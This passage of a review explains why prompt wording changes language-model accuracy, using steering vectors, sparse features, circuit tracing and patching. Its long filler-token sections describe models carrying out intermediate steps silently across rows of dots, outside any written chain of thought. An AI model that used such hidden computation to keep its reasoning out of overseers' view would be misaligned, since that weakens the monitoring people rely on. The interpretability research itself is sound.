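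The effect they were tracing is tiny. Negative personas lowered the average probability of the correct option by 0.27 percentage points compared with positive ones, and the results for racial personas were inconsistent. For each pair, they patched only the questions the model got right with the first persona and wrong with the second. Presumably, the model also got some questions wrong with the first and right with the second. Explaining the average effect requires explaining why one group is larger than the other, which patching only one group cannot do.

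### Adding the difference between two prompts

Steering uses the average difference over many questions, so it is better suited to a general effect. The researcher runs each question with and without a phrase, averages the difference in the residual stream at a chosen layer, and adds the result to new runs that lack the phrase:

v = average of (x with the phrase − x without the phrase)

new x = x + α·v

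The number α sets how strongly v is added. If adding v raises accuracy, v is enough to produce at least part of the phrase's effect. Any large disturbance might change some answers, so the researcher should also separately test a random vector of the same size.

In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) followed this procedure for six occupations, including a corporate lawyer who handles mergers and a professor of corporate law. The model answered the same questions in each role, so that the vectors would reflect the role rather than the subject. They kept only answers in which a judge model could recognise the role, and gave equal weight to questions inside and outside the role's field.

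The resulting vectors were very stable across repeated extractions. With random sampling at a temperature of 1.0, vectors for the same role had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. The vectors also differed reliably between roles, even between the two legal ones.

The vectors' effects on behaviour depended much more on the model. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adding the vector increased the share of answers that were coherent and fully in role by up to 22.8 percentage points. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest increase was 7.0 points, and an ordinary role prompt did about 20 points better than the vector. A vector can therefore consistently reflect a prompt without giving much control over the model. These scores measure how well an answer fits the role, not whether it is correct.

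Sampedro Mazon and colleagues note that an intervention can take a route through the model that ordinary prompts do not, so even a vector that works well may not show how a prompt works. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) gives some evidence of this by comparing persona prompts with a vector that makes a model's answers more emotionally responsive. In Llama and Mistral models, adding the vector moved the internal values along its direction and also changed the score for emotional response. Persona prompts could change the score a lot while moving the internal values only slightly in that direction. If the persona prompts worked mainly through the vector's direction, the score and the internal values should have moved together.

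Programs can also search for a prompt that pushes a model's internal values in a chosen direction. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) reports that many of the resulting prompts look incoherent, but that some of these contain the label of an alternative answer, such as a stray "b". At least some nonsense prompts may therefore have a simple explanation visible in the text.

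### Sparse features and the word "keys"

A vector of differences is hard to interpret, because it mixes everything that changed between the prompts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that developers train to rewrite a model's internal values as a sum of features:

x ≈ f(1)·d(1) + f(2)·d(2) + … + f(n)·d(n)

Each d is the fixed direction of one feature, and each f is that feature's strength in the current text. Training keeps most strengths at zero, so only a few features are active at once. People or language models then label each feature from the texts that activate it. To study a wording effect, a researcher compares each feature's strength across two wordings, or across right and wrong answers.

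Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, tried this on GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter OpenAI model from 2019. The task was indirect object identification, or naming the person who receives something, such as completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They generated 300 such prompts with various names, places, objects and sentence structures.

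The model got 79.7% of the prompts right, but one object accounted for most of the failures. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about "the keys" (93.3%) and on only 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). Accuracy was about 86 percentage points lower with this phrase, although the object has nothing to do with who receives it. On four more random sets of 300 prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" was always at least 75%, so the wording effect is surely real.

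They then looked for its cause among 24,576 features at layer 8. After Holm's correction for multiple comparisons, 146 features differed significantly between failures and successes. The feature with the largest difference was on average 56 times stronger in the failures, and its automatically generated label referred to encryption keys. An appealing explanation was that the word "keys" activated a representation of cryptography in GPT-2, which interfered with finding the right name.

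The evidence doesn't support that explanation. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the feature by subtracting its contribution from the residual stream at every position, then ran the 45 prompts again. If the feature caused the failures, accuracy should have risen, but it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, a difference of one prompt. The link between this feature and the failures is therefore only a correlation, as they also conclude.

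Their counts help explain the correlation. The feature was active in 42 failures and 3 successes, and the prompts about keys also produced 42 failures and 3 successes. The feature seems to have been active whenever the word appeared, whether the model succeeded or failed.

Two other checks weakened the explanation. A simple probe on the raw residual stream predicted failure as well as the 100 most distinctive features did, so the features added labels without improving the prediction. Given a random failure and a random success, each method correctly identified the failure about 93% of the time. And when the team repeated the search on the four other sets of prompts, the features most strongly correlated with failure were different each time, so a different random sample would have led to a different explanation.

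The failed test does not rule out every internal cause. Nine other features had differences almost as large as the first one's, and removing a single feature may do nothing if the others carry the same information. The cause could also lie before layer 8.

The scorer is another possible cause. It checked the first word of the model's continuation and accepted only the recipient's name. "The keys to the" is a common phrase in English, so the model may often have continued with "the" instead of choosing the wrong person. Reading the 42 failed answers would show how often that happened and be much easier than another experiment on features.

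### One task, several circuits

Researchers trace a circuit to learn how the important components work together. They usually start at the answer and work backwards, using a form of patching to find which attention heads affect it, then which earlier heads affect those. To test the circuit, they replace everything outside it with average values and check whether the model can still do the task.

The best-known example is a circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, described in 2022. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the circuit finds the names, suppresses the one that appears twice, and outputs the other. This method should fail if both names appear twice, for example if "Mary was happy" is added before John gives the drink. Yet the full model still gives the right name a higher probability than the other about 89% of the time.

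Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, used such prompts to test whether the circuit survives a change of wording. Their score is the log probability of the right name minus that of the wrong one:

| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit traced on the new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient named once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
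| Recipient named twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Recipient named three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit seems to do better than the full model on the changed prompts. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test. The circuit's duplicate-detecting heads received real input only from the second mention of the giver, because the test had replaced their other inputs with averages. So they could detect only one duplicate, the wrong answer, and the circuit suppressed it almost every time. The full model detects both duplicates and has to choose between them.

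The circuits for the new prompts contained all 26 components of the original. They also kept its 110 connections and added 10 for each extra mention of the recipient, which gives overlaps of 92% and 85%. Some overlap was likely because the team built the new circuits by adding connections to the old one. But when they searched the whole model for the heads that output names, they found the same ones. The two wording changes left most of the mechanism intact, even though the simple three-step description failed.

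The same components can still receive different information. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, introduced a method called ACC++ that traces a separate circuit for each prompt. It needs only one run of the model and no second prompt for comparison. The method starts from the score that a head computes before turning it into an attention weight:

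score for attention from position d to position s = x(d) · Ω · x(s)

The table Ω is fixed for each head. ACC++ breaks Ω down into simple directions and each x into the outputs of earlier components. Each combination of a component and a direction is a possible signal. ACC++ ranks the signals by their contribution to the attention weight, then calculates how the weight would change if it removed them one by one, stopping once the weight would fall below a threshold. The signals removed in this calculation become connections in the circuit. ACC++ then repeats the process for the earlier heads that sent them.

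Franco and colleagues varied the order of the two names and used 15 surface wordings, such as sentences starting with "While" or "Then". They compared the circuits for two prompts by the share of connections in common, counting a connection only if it used the same direction in both. The circuits in GPT-2 small formed two clear clusters, one for each order of the names. Those in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, formed more and smaller clusters that followed the surface wording. Two models can therefore do the same task but be sensitive to different parts of the prompt.

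One of the GPT-2 heads that output the name relied on different signals depending on whether the recipient came first or second. When the recipient came second, several earlier heads marked that name with a signal automatically labeled "second item in a parallel pair". When the recipient came first, that signal could not work, and the head relied on more general cues about sentence structure.

This fits the earlier result because Nainani and colleagues counted the components and connections the model reused, while ACC++ also distinguishes the signals those connections carry. Components were also shared across four languages, with partly different signals.

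ACC++ has limits as an explanation of wording effects. Franco and colleagues traced only prompts that the model got right, so the clusters show different ways of succeeding and do not explain why a wording would cause failure. The method also stops at MLPs without tracing what led them to send a signal. A language model wrote the labels, and the share of signals whose labels passed a statistical test was 63% in GPT-2 but only 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B. (A later section discusses whether a circuit explanation is unique.)

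Larger changes to a prompt can make a model use different attention heads. Nam and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct simple tasks, such as turning a singular noun into a plural, using either ten worked examples or a written instruction with one example. They multiplied the output of each attention head by a number between 0 and 1, then adjusted these numbers to keep one kind of prompt working and disable the other. They adjusted the numbers on five tasks and tested them on a sixth.

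When plurals were the sixth task, disabling the instruction prompts cut their accuracy from 98% to 0% but left the ten-example prompts at 92%. Disabling the ten-example prompts also cut their accuracy from 98% to 0%, but it lowered the instruction prompts to 21%. Across the six tasks, the prompts that were supposed to keep working did so for three tasks in one direction and four in the other. The two formats therefore rely on partly separate heads, and an explanation that fits one may not fit the other.

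### Prompts that ask for reasoning

Reasoning prompts have much larger effects than most changes of wording, so they should be easier to study. But they make patching difficult, because a chain of thought can be dozens of tokens long and a direct answer has no positions that correspond to those tokens.

Dura and colleagues dealt with this by copying outputs from many positions into one. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, 32 arithmetic word problems. One prompt contained an example with reasoning, and the other contained an example with only the answer. Both led the model to write "The answer is" before its result. The researchers saved the outputs of attention heads during the written reasoning and copied them into the run with the answer-only example, at the position just after that phrase.

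Copying the output of a single head made no meaningful difference. Copying the outputs of a set of heads moved the next-token probabilities towards those of the reasoning run. Values from a different problem had a weaker effect in the same direction, so the heads probably carried more than the numbers in the current problem. Random values did not have this effect.

The next test was whether the model needs these heads. Dura and colleagues set the outputs of various heads to zero and counted how many of the 32 problems the model still got right:

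| Heads set to zero | With reasoning | Direct answer | Bare equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 10 | 11 |
| Set chosen with values from the same problem | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Set chosen with random values | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Heads picked at random | 12 | 5 | 11 |

The chosen heads clearly matter more than heads picked at random. But the model also needs them for direct answers and bare equations, so they are not specific to reasoning. The set chosen with random values is a stricter comparison, because those heads had responded most to meaningless input, and removing them did almost as much damage. With reasoning, the results for the two sets differ by only four problems, which is weak evidence that one set carries a special reasoning signal. The two prompts also used different example problems, so the reasoning was not the only difference.

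Dura and colleagues describe their result as a set of overlapping functions, including keeping the worked example separate from the new problem and producing numbers. *How to think step-by-step*, which studied Llama-2 7B, notes that models often have backup components that can do the same job, so switching one component off may show nothing. It therefore looked for parallel routes without switching any of them off.

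Another study, *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), only measured neuron activity. It found that reasoning prompts reduced activation on open-domain tasks and increased it on closed-domain ones. This difference could cause better answers or just result from processing different text. For now, the best explanation of why "Let's think step by step" helps is that the model writes out the steps, which is visible in the output.

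### Personas and emotional phrases

No known study traces an accuracy gain from a persona or an emotional phrase to its cause inside a large model. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which uses sparse autoencoders to compare a model's default assistant with its personas, reports that research on how models represent personas is limited. Most of this research measures how a model sounds. *Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour* (2025) instead looks for directions inside a model that raise accuracy, partly because earlier work had found that persona prompts had no effect or a slightly negative one.

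The closest attempt used models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. Wang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering*, gave models the role of a mathematics teacher for arithmetic and of a quiz contestant for common-sense questions. They found the 15 sparse features that the role prompts strengthened most, combined them into a vector, and added it to runs without the role. All the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. Some of the results without worked examples were:

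| Model and test | No role | Role prompt | Role features added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, arithmetic (SVAMP) | 37.5% | 75.3% | 45.1% |
| Gemma2-2B, arithmetic (SVAMP) | 31.6% | 55.1% | 34.2% |
| Gemma2-2B, common sense | 17.2% | 25.9% | 20.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B, common sense | 31.9% | 27.3% | 39.8% |

The results in the table suggest that the features don't explain why role-playing helps, although Wang and colleagues conclude that they do. For Gemma2-9B on arithmetic, the role prompt gained almost 38 points and adding the features gained fewer than 8, so the features don't reproduce most of the prompt's effect. For Llama3.1-8B, adding the features raised accuracy, while the prompt they came from lowered it.

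The feature labels are also weaker evidence than they seem. The strongest features had labels such as "math" for the teacher and "quiz" for the contestant, but Wang and colleagues averaged feature strengths over all the tokens in the prompt, including the role description. A quiz feature would be active there simply because the description mentions a quiz.

Some of the gains may not come from better reasoning. On the common-sense questions, which had five options, Gemma2-2B scored 17.2% without a role, below the 20% expected from guessing. With one worked example, it scored 56.4%. Many of its answers without an example were probably unreadable or ran past the 150-token limit. A role prompt could raise the score by making the model finish with a clear answer.

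The evidence on emotional wording is about how models recognise emotion in a text. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) used probes to find emotional information inside models, then patching to test whether the models use it to name a text's emotion. On one set of texts, patching moved the prediction towards the emotion of the source text in 75% to 87.5% of attempts, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. Models therefore use internal signals about emotion when asked to recognise it, but this does not show whether the same signals affect a mathematics answer when the prompt includes "This is very important to my career".

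A convincing study would need to show that adding the suspected features to a neutral prompt raises accuracy on held-out questions, and that removing them while the phrase is still in the prompt eliminates the gain. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues only added features. A convincing study would also need a gain large enough to trace, and the average gains from emotional phrases in earlier sections were mostly too small or too unreliable.

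## How meaningless filler text improves answers

Filler tokens are text with no information about the task, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, placed between a question and its answer. Some recent models answer more accurately with filler, even when they write out no reasoning. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) traced this effect from test scores to the values inside two very large open models. Its account is much more complete than any explanation of why a persona or an emotional phrase changes a score.

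### From no effect to large gains

The first tests found that filler text did not improve answers. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a chain of thought helps because of its content or because every extra token gives the model more computation. They replaced the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter chat model with groups of three dots, up to the length of the longest chain of thought they had sampled for each question. The dots did not raise accuracy on any of eight multiple-choice benchmarks and lowered it slightly on some.

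The test had little room to show a gain, though, because even real reasoning changed accuracy by less than 5 points on seven of the eight benchmarks. The exception was a set of algebra problems, where it raised accuracy by 15 points. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, a 2023 post about work at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also reports no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.

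In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that a transformer can learn to use filler dots. They trained a 34-million-parameter model on a puzzle called 3SUM, where it must decide whether a list contains three numbers whose digits sum to a multiple of 10 in every position. The list 01, 10, 73, 27 does, because the
last three numbers give 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. With dots before the answer, the model reached 100% accuracy. Without them, it fell further behind as the lists got longer, even with five times as many training steps.

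Pfau and colleagues describe how a model could use the dots to solve the puzzle. In one layer, it would add a different pair of items at each dot. In the next, it would check at each dot whether a third item brings that pair's sum to zero. The final position would then attend to all the dots to find a match. The model learned to use dots only when its training also included written solutions that split the puzzle into independent pairs. Training on solutions in which each step depended on earlier results, as in ordinary reasoning, was not enough.

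Filler can't extend a chain of dependent steps beyond the model's number of layers, because each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. In a model with 60 layers, a hundred dots add 6,000 layer computations, but the model processes the dots in parallel, so the longest chain is still 60 layers. A written chain of thought can exceed this limit, because each token the model writes is fed back into the first layer and can carry an earlier result.

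Pfau and colleagues argue that transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, even if the number of filler tokens grows polynomially with the input length. Fixed-depth circuits can solve every problem in this class. Filler may still let a transformer solve more of these problems, probably including 3SUM.

Later studies found gains in models that had no special training with filler. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) added runs of spaces, line breaks, dots and other characters to prompts for open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest model gained the most, up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice questions, though that figure is the best result across six characters and many lengths. Jang and colleagues counted the option letter with the highest probability as the answer, and Hua and colleagues found that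 scores computed this way can vary widely between templates. Some of the gain may therefore come from a shift in the model's preference for certain letters.

According to Brauer and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research showed in 2025 and 2026 that filler helps much larger models, including recent Gemini and Claude Opus models. On questions that require linking three facts, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%.

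### Four tasks with hidden steps

Brauer and colleagues needed models whose internal values they could examine, so they used DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (one trillion parameters). They told the models to answer immediately and gave them five solved examples that contained filler but no reasoning. Each task required at least one intermediate value that the models never wrote down.

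| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Two facts | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letters | The last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Equations | The value of an expression, given several linked variables | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

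In one of the equation problems, the variable "bec" is 50, "cad" is 2 × bec − 21, and the model must find 2 × cad − 29. It has to calculate 100, 79, 158 and finally 129 without writing any steps, while ignoring other variables in the list. Kimi K2 received a slightly easier version of this task.

The table seems to report results for filler lengths that worked well, which would exaggerate the smaller gains most. On the equations, every length tested gave a statistically significant gain. Dots, counting and the alphabet all helped about equally, but scrambled sequences did roughly 10 points worse on the one-fact task. Filler before the question did not help, which makes sense because tokens there cannot attend to the question.

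The two-fact result for DeepSeek V3 is also a small average gain made up of many changes in both directions. Counting turned 135 of 1,500 answers from wrong to right, but accuracy rose by only about three points. The p-value that Brauer and colleagues report for this comparison implies that roughly 85 answers went from right to wrong.

They also tested Kimi K2.5, a newer model trained to reason, while preventing it from writing any reasoning. Filler raised its accuracy on the equations from 31% to 46%. The model gained about as much when it wrote the counting sequence itself, although it produced filler as instructed in only 71% of attempts. Qwen 3 480B, another very large open model, gained four points on the letter task and nothing on addition.

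### From the question to the dots to the answer

Brauer and colleagues measured attention in DeepSeek V3 to see how the filler was involved. Without filler, the position that produces the answer attends directly to the question. The question's share of that attention peaks at 15.8% in layer 40, and most of the rest goes to the system message and the worked examples. With 100 dots as filler, the question's share in the same layer falls to 3–4%, while the dots receive 18%. The dots attend to the question and to one another. Brauer and colleagues describe this as a relay that carries information from the question to the filler and then to the answer.

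Any added text takes some share of the attention, so the researchers next examined what information the dots contained. They used the logit lens, which converts intermediate values into token probabilities, and looked only at number tokens.

For the question about tungsten and carbon, the model needs the numbers 74 and 6 and their sum, 80. When questions like this included ten dots of filler, the first number appeared most strongly at the first few dots and the second number at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. Without filler, the two numbers were harder to detect and did not appear in this order.

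The lens also shows where the calculation fails. When DeepSeek V3 gave a wrong answer, both atomic numbers were often present but their sum was missing, so the model had usually recalled the facts and failed to add them. With ten dots, the sum was among the two strongest number tokens for 21.7% of right answers and 2.0% of wrong ones. When the model failed on questions about capital cities, the fact itself was more often missing.

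When the model solved the equations without filler, the intermediate values formed at the answer position in order, from earlier layers to later ones. With filler, they appeared across the dots in the same layer order. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The model therefore seems to use the dots to spread out a calculation it would otherwise attempt at a single position. This is a visual comparison on one task, as Brauer and colleagues acknowledge, and it does not prove that the model uses different methods with filler and with written reasoning.

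These readings depend on knowing which numbers to look for. To test whether they could find the hidden values without that knowledge, Brauer and colleagues wrote a program that applies the lens at every filler position in the second half of the layers. It subtracts each token's average probability over all the questions, sums the results across layers and positions, and keeps the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For one question, the list included the Chinese character for boron, "Neptune", "93", "5" and "Np". Boron is element 5 and neptunium is element 93, so the question was evidently about their atomic numbers.

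When a model answered correctly, the hidden values were among the top two tokens of the relevant kind 35% to 85% of the time, depending on the task and model. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the whole list and guessed the values, it was right 82% to 94% of the time. Sonnet almost never succeeded with a list from a different question, so it was not just guessing from the type of task. It needed contextual clues, such as the names of elements. On the equations, which have no such clues, Sonnet did no better than the list's top two numbers.

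### Copying the dots from one question to another

Brauer and colleagues used a form of activation patching to test whether the values at the dots affect the answer. A model stores the values that later positions read through attention, so the researchers could replace the stored values for the dots and change nothing else.

For instance, silicon's atomic number plus 62 is 76, and oxygen's plus 62 is 70. If the dots carry the atomic number, copying the dots from the silicon question into the oxygen question should move the model towards 76. The researchers did this for 500 pairs of one-fact questions with 100 dots. The answer to the other question rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The rate was 22% among pairs where the model had originally got the question being run wrong and the other question right.

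The equations gave a similar result. The other problem's answer rose from 236th place to 15th, and the model gave it in 6.4% of cases. The copied dots changed the model's answer in 34.7% of cases, usually to a third number, so they clearly affected the calculation but more often disrupted it than replaced its result with the other problem's.

A more precise version used two-fact questions that differed only in the first element. With 50 dots, the filler took up 53 positions, and the lens had detected the first atomic number at 12 of them. Copying those 12 moved the other question's answer up by 65 places, compared with 70 places for all 53 and 12 places for the remaining 41. This is the study's best evidence for its explanation, because the positions where the lens found the number also had most of the effect on the answer.

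The rate of complete swaps may be low because the original question is still in the prompt and the answer position can attend to it, so the model receives conflicting information. The experiment also does not measure how much of the accuracy gain comes from the values stored in the dots. A direct test would replace those values with averages from many questions and check whether accuracy falls to its level without filler.

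The internal tests used quantised models, whose weights had been rounded to four bits to save memory. Filler still raised accuracy in these versions, and repeating the two-fact lens analysis at higher precision gave almost the same results for DeepSeek V3. Brauer and colleagues did not repeat every test at higher precision. They also chose tasks whose intermediate values are single numbers or names. The lens can only show values that correspond to tokens, so it might reveal much less about a task whose hidden steps are harder to name.

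### Different fillers, tasks and models

The effect is less uniform in a broader set of tests. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on multiplying two four-digit numbers and on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations. Each prompt had ten worked examples, and the filler was the numbers from 1 to 100. Some of the results were:

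| Model | Nested arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

Much of Claude Opus 4.6's apparent 30-point gain on the arithmetic may come from the way the researchers filtered its outputs. They could not make this model begin with the answer, so it often wrote out reasoning despite being told not to, especially on harder problems. Discarding those outputs left an easier set of problems. The researchers could prevent Opus 4.5 from writing out reasoning, and its accuracy with counting was then about 10 points lower than when they discarded outputs.

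The effect of filler also depended on the kind of filler and on whether the prompt included worked examples. Baherwani and colleagues tested 17 kinds, including animal names, digits of pi and the word "pause", on Qwen3-235B's multiplication. At one filler length, 13 of the 17 lowered accuracy when the prompt had no examples, but all 17 raised it when the prompt had ten, by an average of 2.1 points. The examples contained the same filler, so they may have shown the model that it should answer normally after the odd text.

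Filler can also lower scores sharply. Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on the multiplication problems without filler and close to zero when the filler was a list of animals, fruits or colours. With these lists, the model produced very long outputs instead of short answers. The drop therefore reflects a change in how the model responded, and may have little to do with how well it can multiply.

One result is hard to reconcile with the relay from question to filler to answer. With no worked examples, counting raised Qwen3-235B's multiplication score from 57.3% to 60.9%. When Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, including the question, the score was still 60.7%. The model could not have used the filler to process the question, so this gain must have another cause. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may change how attention is distributed or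 alter the effect of each token's position. The gain is also much smaller than DeepSeek V3's 30 points on the equations, so the two gains may have different mechanisms.

They also used patching to study why animal names helped Qwen3-235B count the variables in a piece of code much more than Fibonacci numbers did. Copying the internal values for the animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers recovered over 90% of the difference at every layer they tested from 0 to 30. The result at layer 0 is less informative than those at later layers, because the values there are still little more than the filler words themselves, so copying them is almost the same as changing the words. Copying at layer 50 recovered about half of the difference, and at layer 70 or above it recovered none, so the rest of the model must have used whatever the animal names contributed before layer 70.

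### Why repeating the question can help

Repeating the prompt also adds text without new information, but that text is relevant to the task. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave the whole prompt twice to seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, and told them not to reason. Repetition significantly improved performance in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly worsened it. The significance threshold was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would have produced only about seven significant results, with some in each direction.

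Repeating a prompt can help because each token can attend only to earlier positions. Suppose a prompt lists four answer options and then asks the question. The model first processes the options without any information about the question. If the prompt is repeated, every token in the second copy can attend to the entire first copy, so the model can relate each option to the question when it processes the options again.

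The results fit this explanation. Repetition helped more when the options came before the question than when they came after it. On a test that lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th, repetition raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite from 21% to 97%. When the model reaches the 25th name in the second copy, it has already read the request. Leviathan and colleagues designed this test to show the benefit of repetition, so the gain is weak evidence about ordinary questions. They also cite an earlier study that repeated only the question and found no gain. That is expected if the question came last, because its tokens could already attend to everything before it.

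The second puzzle from Pfau and colleagues works on the same principle. The model received a list of disguised numbers before the code for undoing the disguise, so it could not work on the numbers as it first processed them. When filler after the code repeated the list, the model reached 94% accuracy.

When Leviathan and colleagues let models reason step by step, repeating the prompt gave 5 significant gains, 1 loss and 22 results with no clear difference. They point out that reasoning often begins by restating the question, so the model may already be getting most of the benefit.

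They also replaced the second copy with an equally long row of dots, which did not improve accuracy, so the extra length alone was not enough. But DeepSeek V3, which was in this study, gained 30 points from filler on Brauer and colleagues' equations. The two studies used different tasks and prompts. Brauer and colleagues included worked examples with filler, whereas Leviathan and colleagues followed the dots with an instruction to ignore them. Nobody has varied these one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

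### Why filler was easier to explain

The effect of filler on the equations was unusually well suited to this kind of research. A 30-point gain is a large difference to trace, and the model answers immediately, so there is no long chain of thought through which a small change could spread. Because prompts in the same test contain the same number of dots, researchers can copy values between questions without matching up different phrases. They also know the intermediate values in advance. A sentence such as "Take a deep breath" usually has none of these advantages.

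Even here, the explanation has a large gap. Extra positions should help most with work that a model can do in parallel, such as recalling two facts. But DeepSeek V3 gained only three points on that task and 30 on the equations, where each step depends on the previous one. The larger gain is compatible with the theory, because the chain of steps is short enough to fit within the model's layers, but the theory does not predict it. The model might compute the same value at several dots, making it more reliable, or the dots might help it pick the right variable from the list. Brauer and colleagues tested neither possibility and have not identified the attention heads that carry the information.

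It is also unclear why some models can use filler and others of similar size cannot. Jang and colleagues examined versions of the open OLMo-2 model saved during training and concluded that the ability develops gradually, but their finding does not show what in the training produces it. Baherwani and colleagues tried to strengthen the effect in Qwen3-235B by rewarding correct answers and letting the model choose its own filler. On multiplication, the model soon settled on the names of colours and fruits and the NATO phonetic alphabet. Its answers improved, but filler gave it no lasting advantage over answering without filler.

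## Judging a proposed explanation, and why most fall short

People can easily invent a reason for an odd wording effect after seeing the result. If a rude prompt works better than a polite one, they can suggest that rudeness signals urgency, and if the polite one works better, that politeness signals careful writing. An explanation therefore deserves belief only if it passes tests that a wrong one would probably fail.

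### Four tests for an explanation

An explanation names a cause, which may be a property of the text or a computation inside the model. A good one should pass four tests:

1. It correctly predicts the effect of wordings that nobody has tried yet.
2. Changing the named cause inside the model changes the result.
3. The cause accounts for most of the effect.
4. Rival explanations fail.

The first test takes the least work because it needs only new prompts. The tester should write down which prompts ought to do better, and roughly by how much, before running them.

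The second test needs good controls, as Yavuz (2026) found in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, using Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. The model chose between two cities in questions about capitals. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the values hardly differ between questions. The model depended on a nearly constant signal, and Yavuz found no evidence that it carried information about a particular capital. Without this second comparison, the first would have looked like good evidence that the selected neurons helped the model identify the capital.

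Someone studying a wording effect should therefore copy values between the two wordings, not just set them to zero. A second control is to remove components that matter for a different task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found that removing another task's circuit lowered accuracy about as much as removing the task's own circuit. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific to their tasks but much less consistent within a task.

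For the third test, a researcher can add the suspected cause to the original prompt's run and calculate a share:

share explained = (accuracy with the cause added − original accuracy) / (accuracy with the new wording − original accuracy)

In the role-playing study described earlier, the role prompt raised Gemma2-9B's arithmetic score by 37.8 points. The role features alone raised it by 7.6 points, which is 20% of the prompt's gain. Keeping the new wording but removing the proposed cause gives a second estimate of this share, which may be different.

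The fourth test requires an experiment in which the explanations predict different results, like the controls for length and meaning described earlier.

### Three explanations compared

The first two explanations in this table are the kind of guess people make about odd prompts, and the third comes from research on filler.

| Test | Rude prompts resemble technical text | The Star Trek prompt evokes competence | Filler gives the model more positions to compute in |
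|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts new wordings | No | No | Mostly |
| Changing the cause changes the result | Untested | Untested | Yes |
| Accounts for most of the effect | Unknown | No reliable effect to account for | Unmeasured |
| Rivals fail | No | No | Partly |

One proposed explanation for why rude prompts can improve accuracy is that technical writing is blunt and usually accurate, so a blunt prompt makes the model continue in the same accurate style. But in the 2025 tone study, the prompt most like technical writing was the neutral one, which had no opening phrase. It scored lower than the very rude prompt, which used insults rarely found in manuals, such as "you poor creature".

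Other tone experiments don't fit the idea any better. Dobariya and Kumar discuss a 2024 study that tested GPT-4 with prompts at eight levels of politeness. The lowest and highest scores, 73.86% and 79.09%, came from neighbouring levels, while the rudest and politest prompts scored less than a point apart. In the 570-question experiment by Kumar and Dobariya, GPT-4o averaged 88.63% with a flattering prompt and 87.84% with the neutral one. The difference is small, but flattery is very unlike technical writing. On the three models that Cai and colleagues tested, very rude prompts usually did slightly worse.

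Dobariya and Kumar do not propose this explanation. They say it is unclear how phrasing affects the results and suggest looking at perplexity and length, which are rival explanations that nobody has ruled out.

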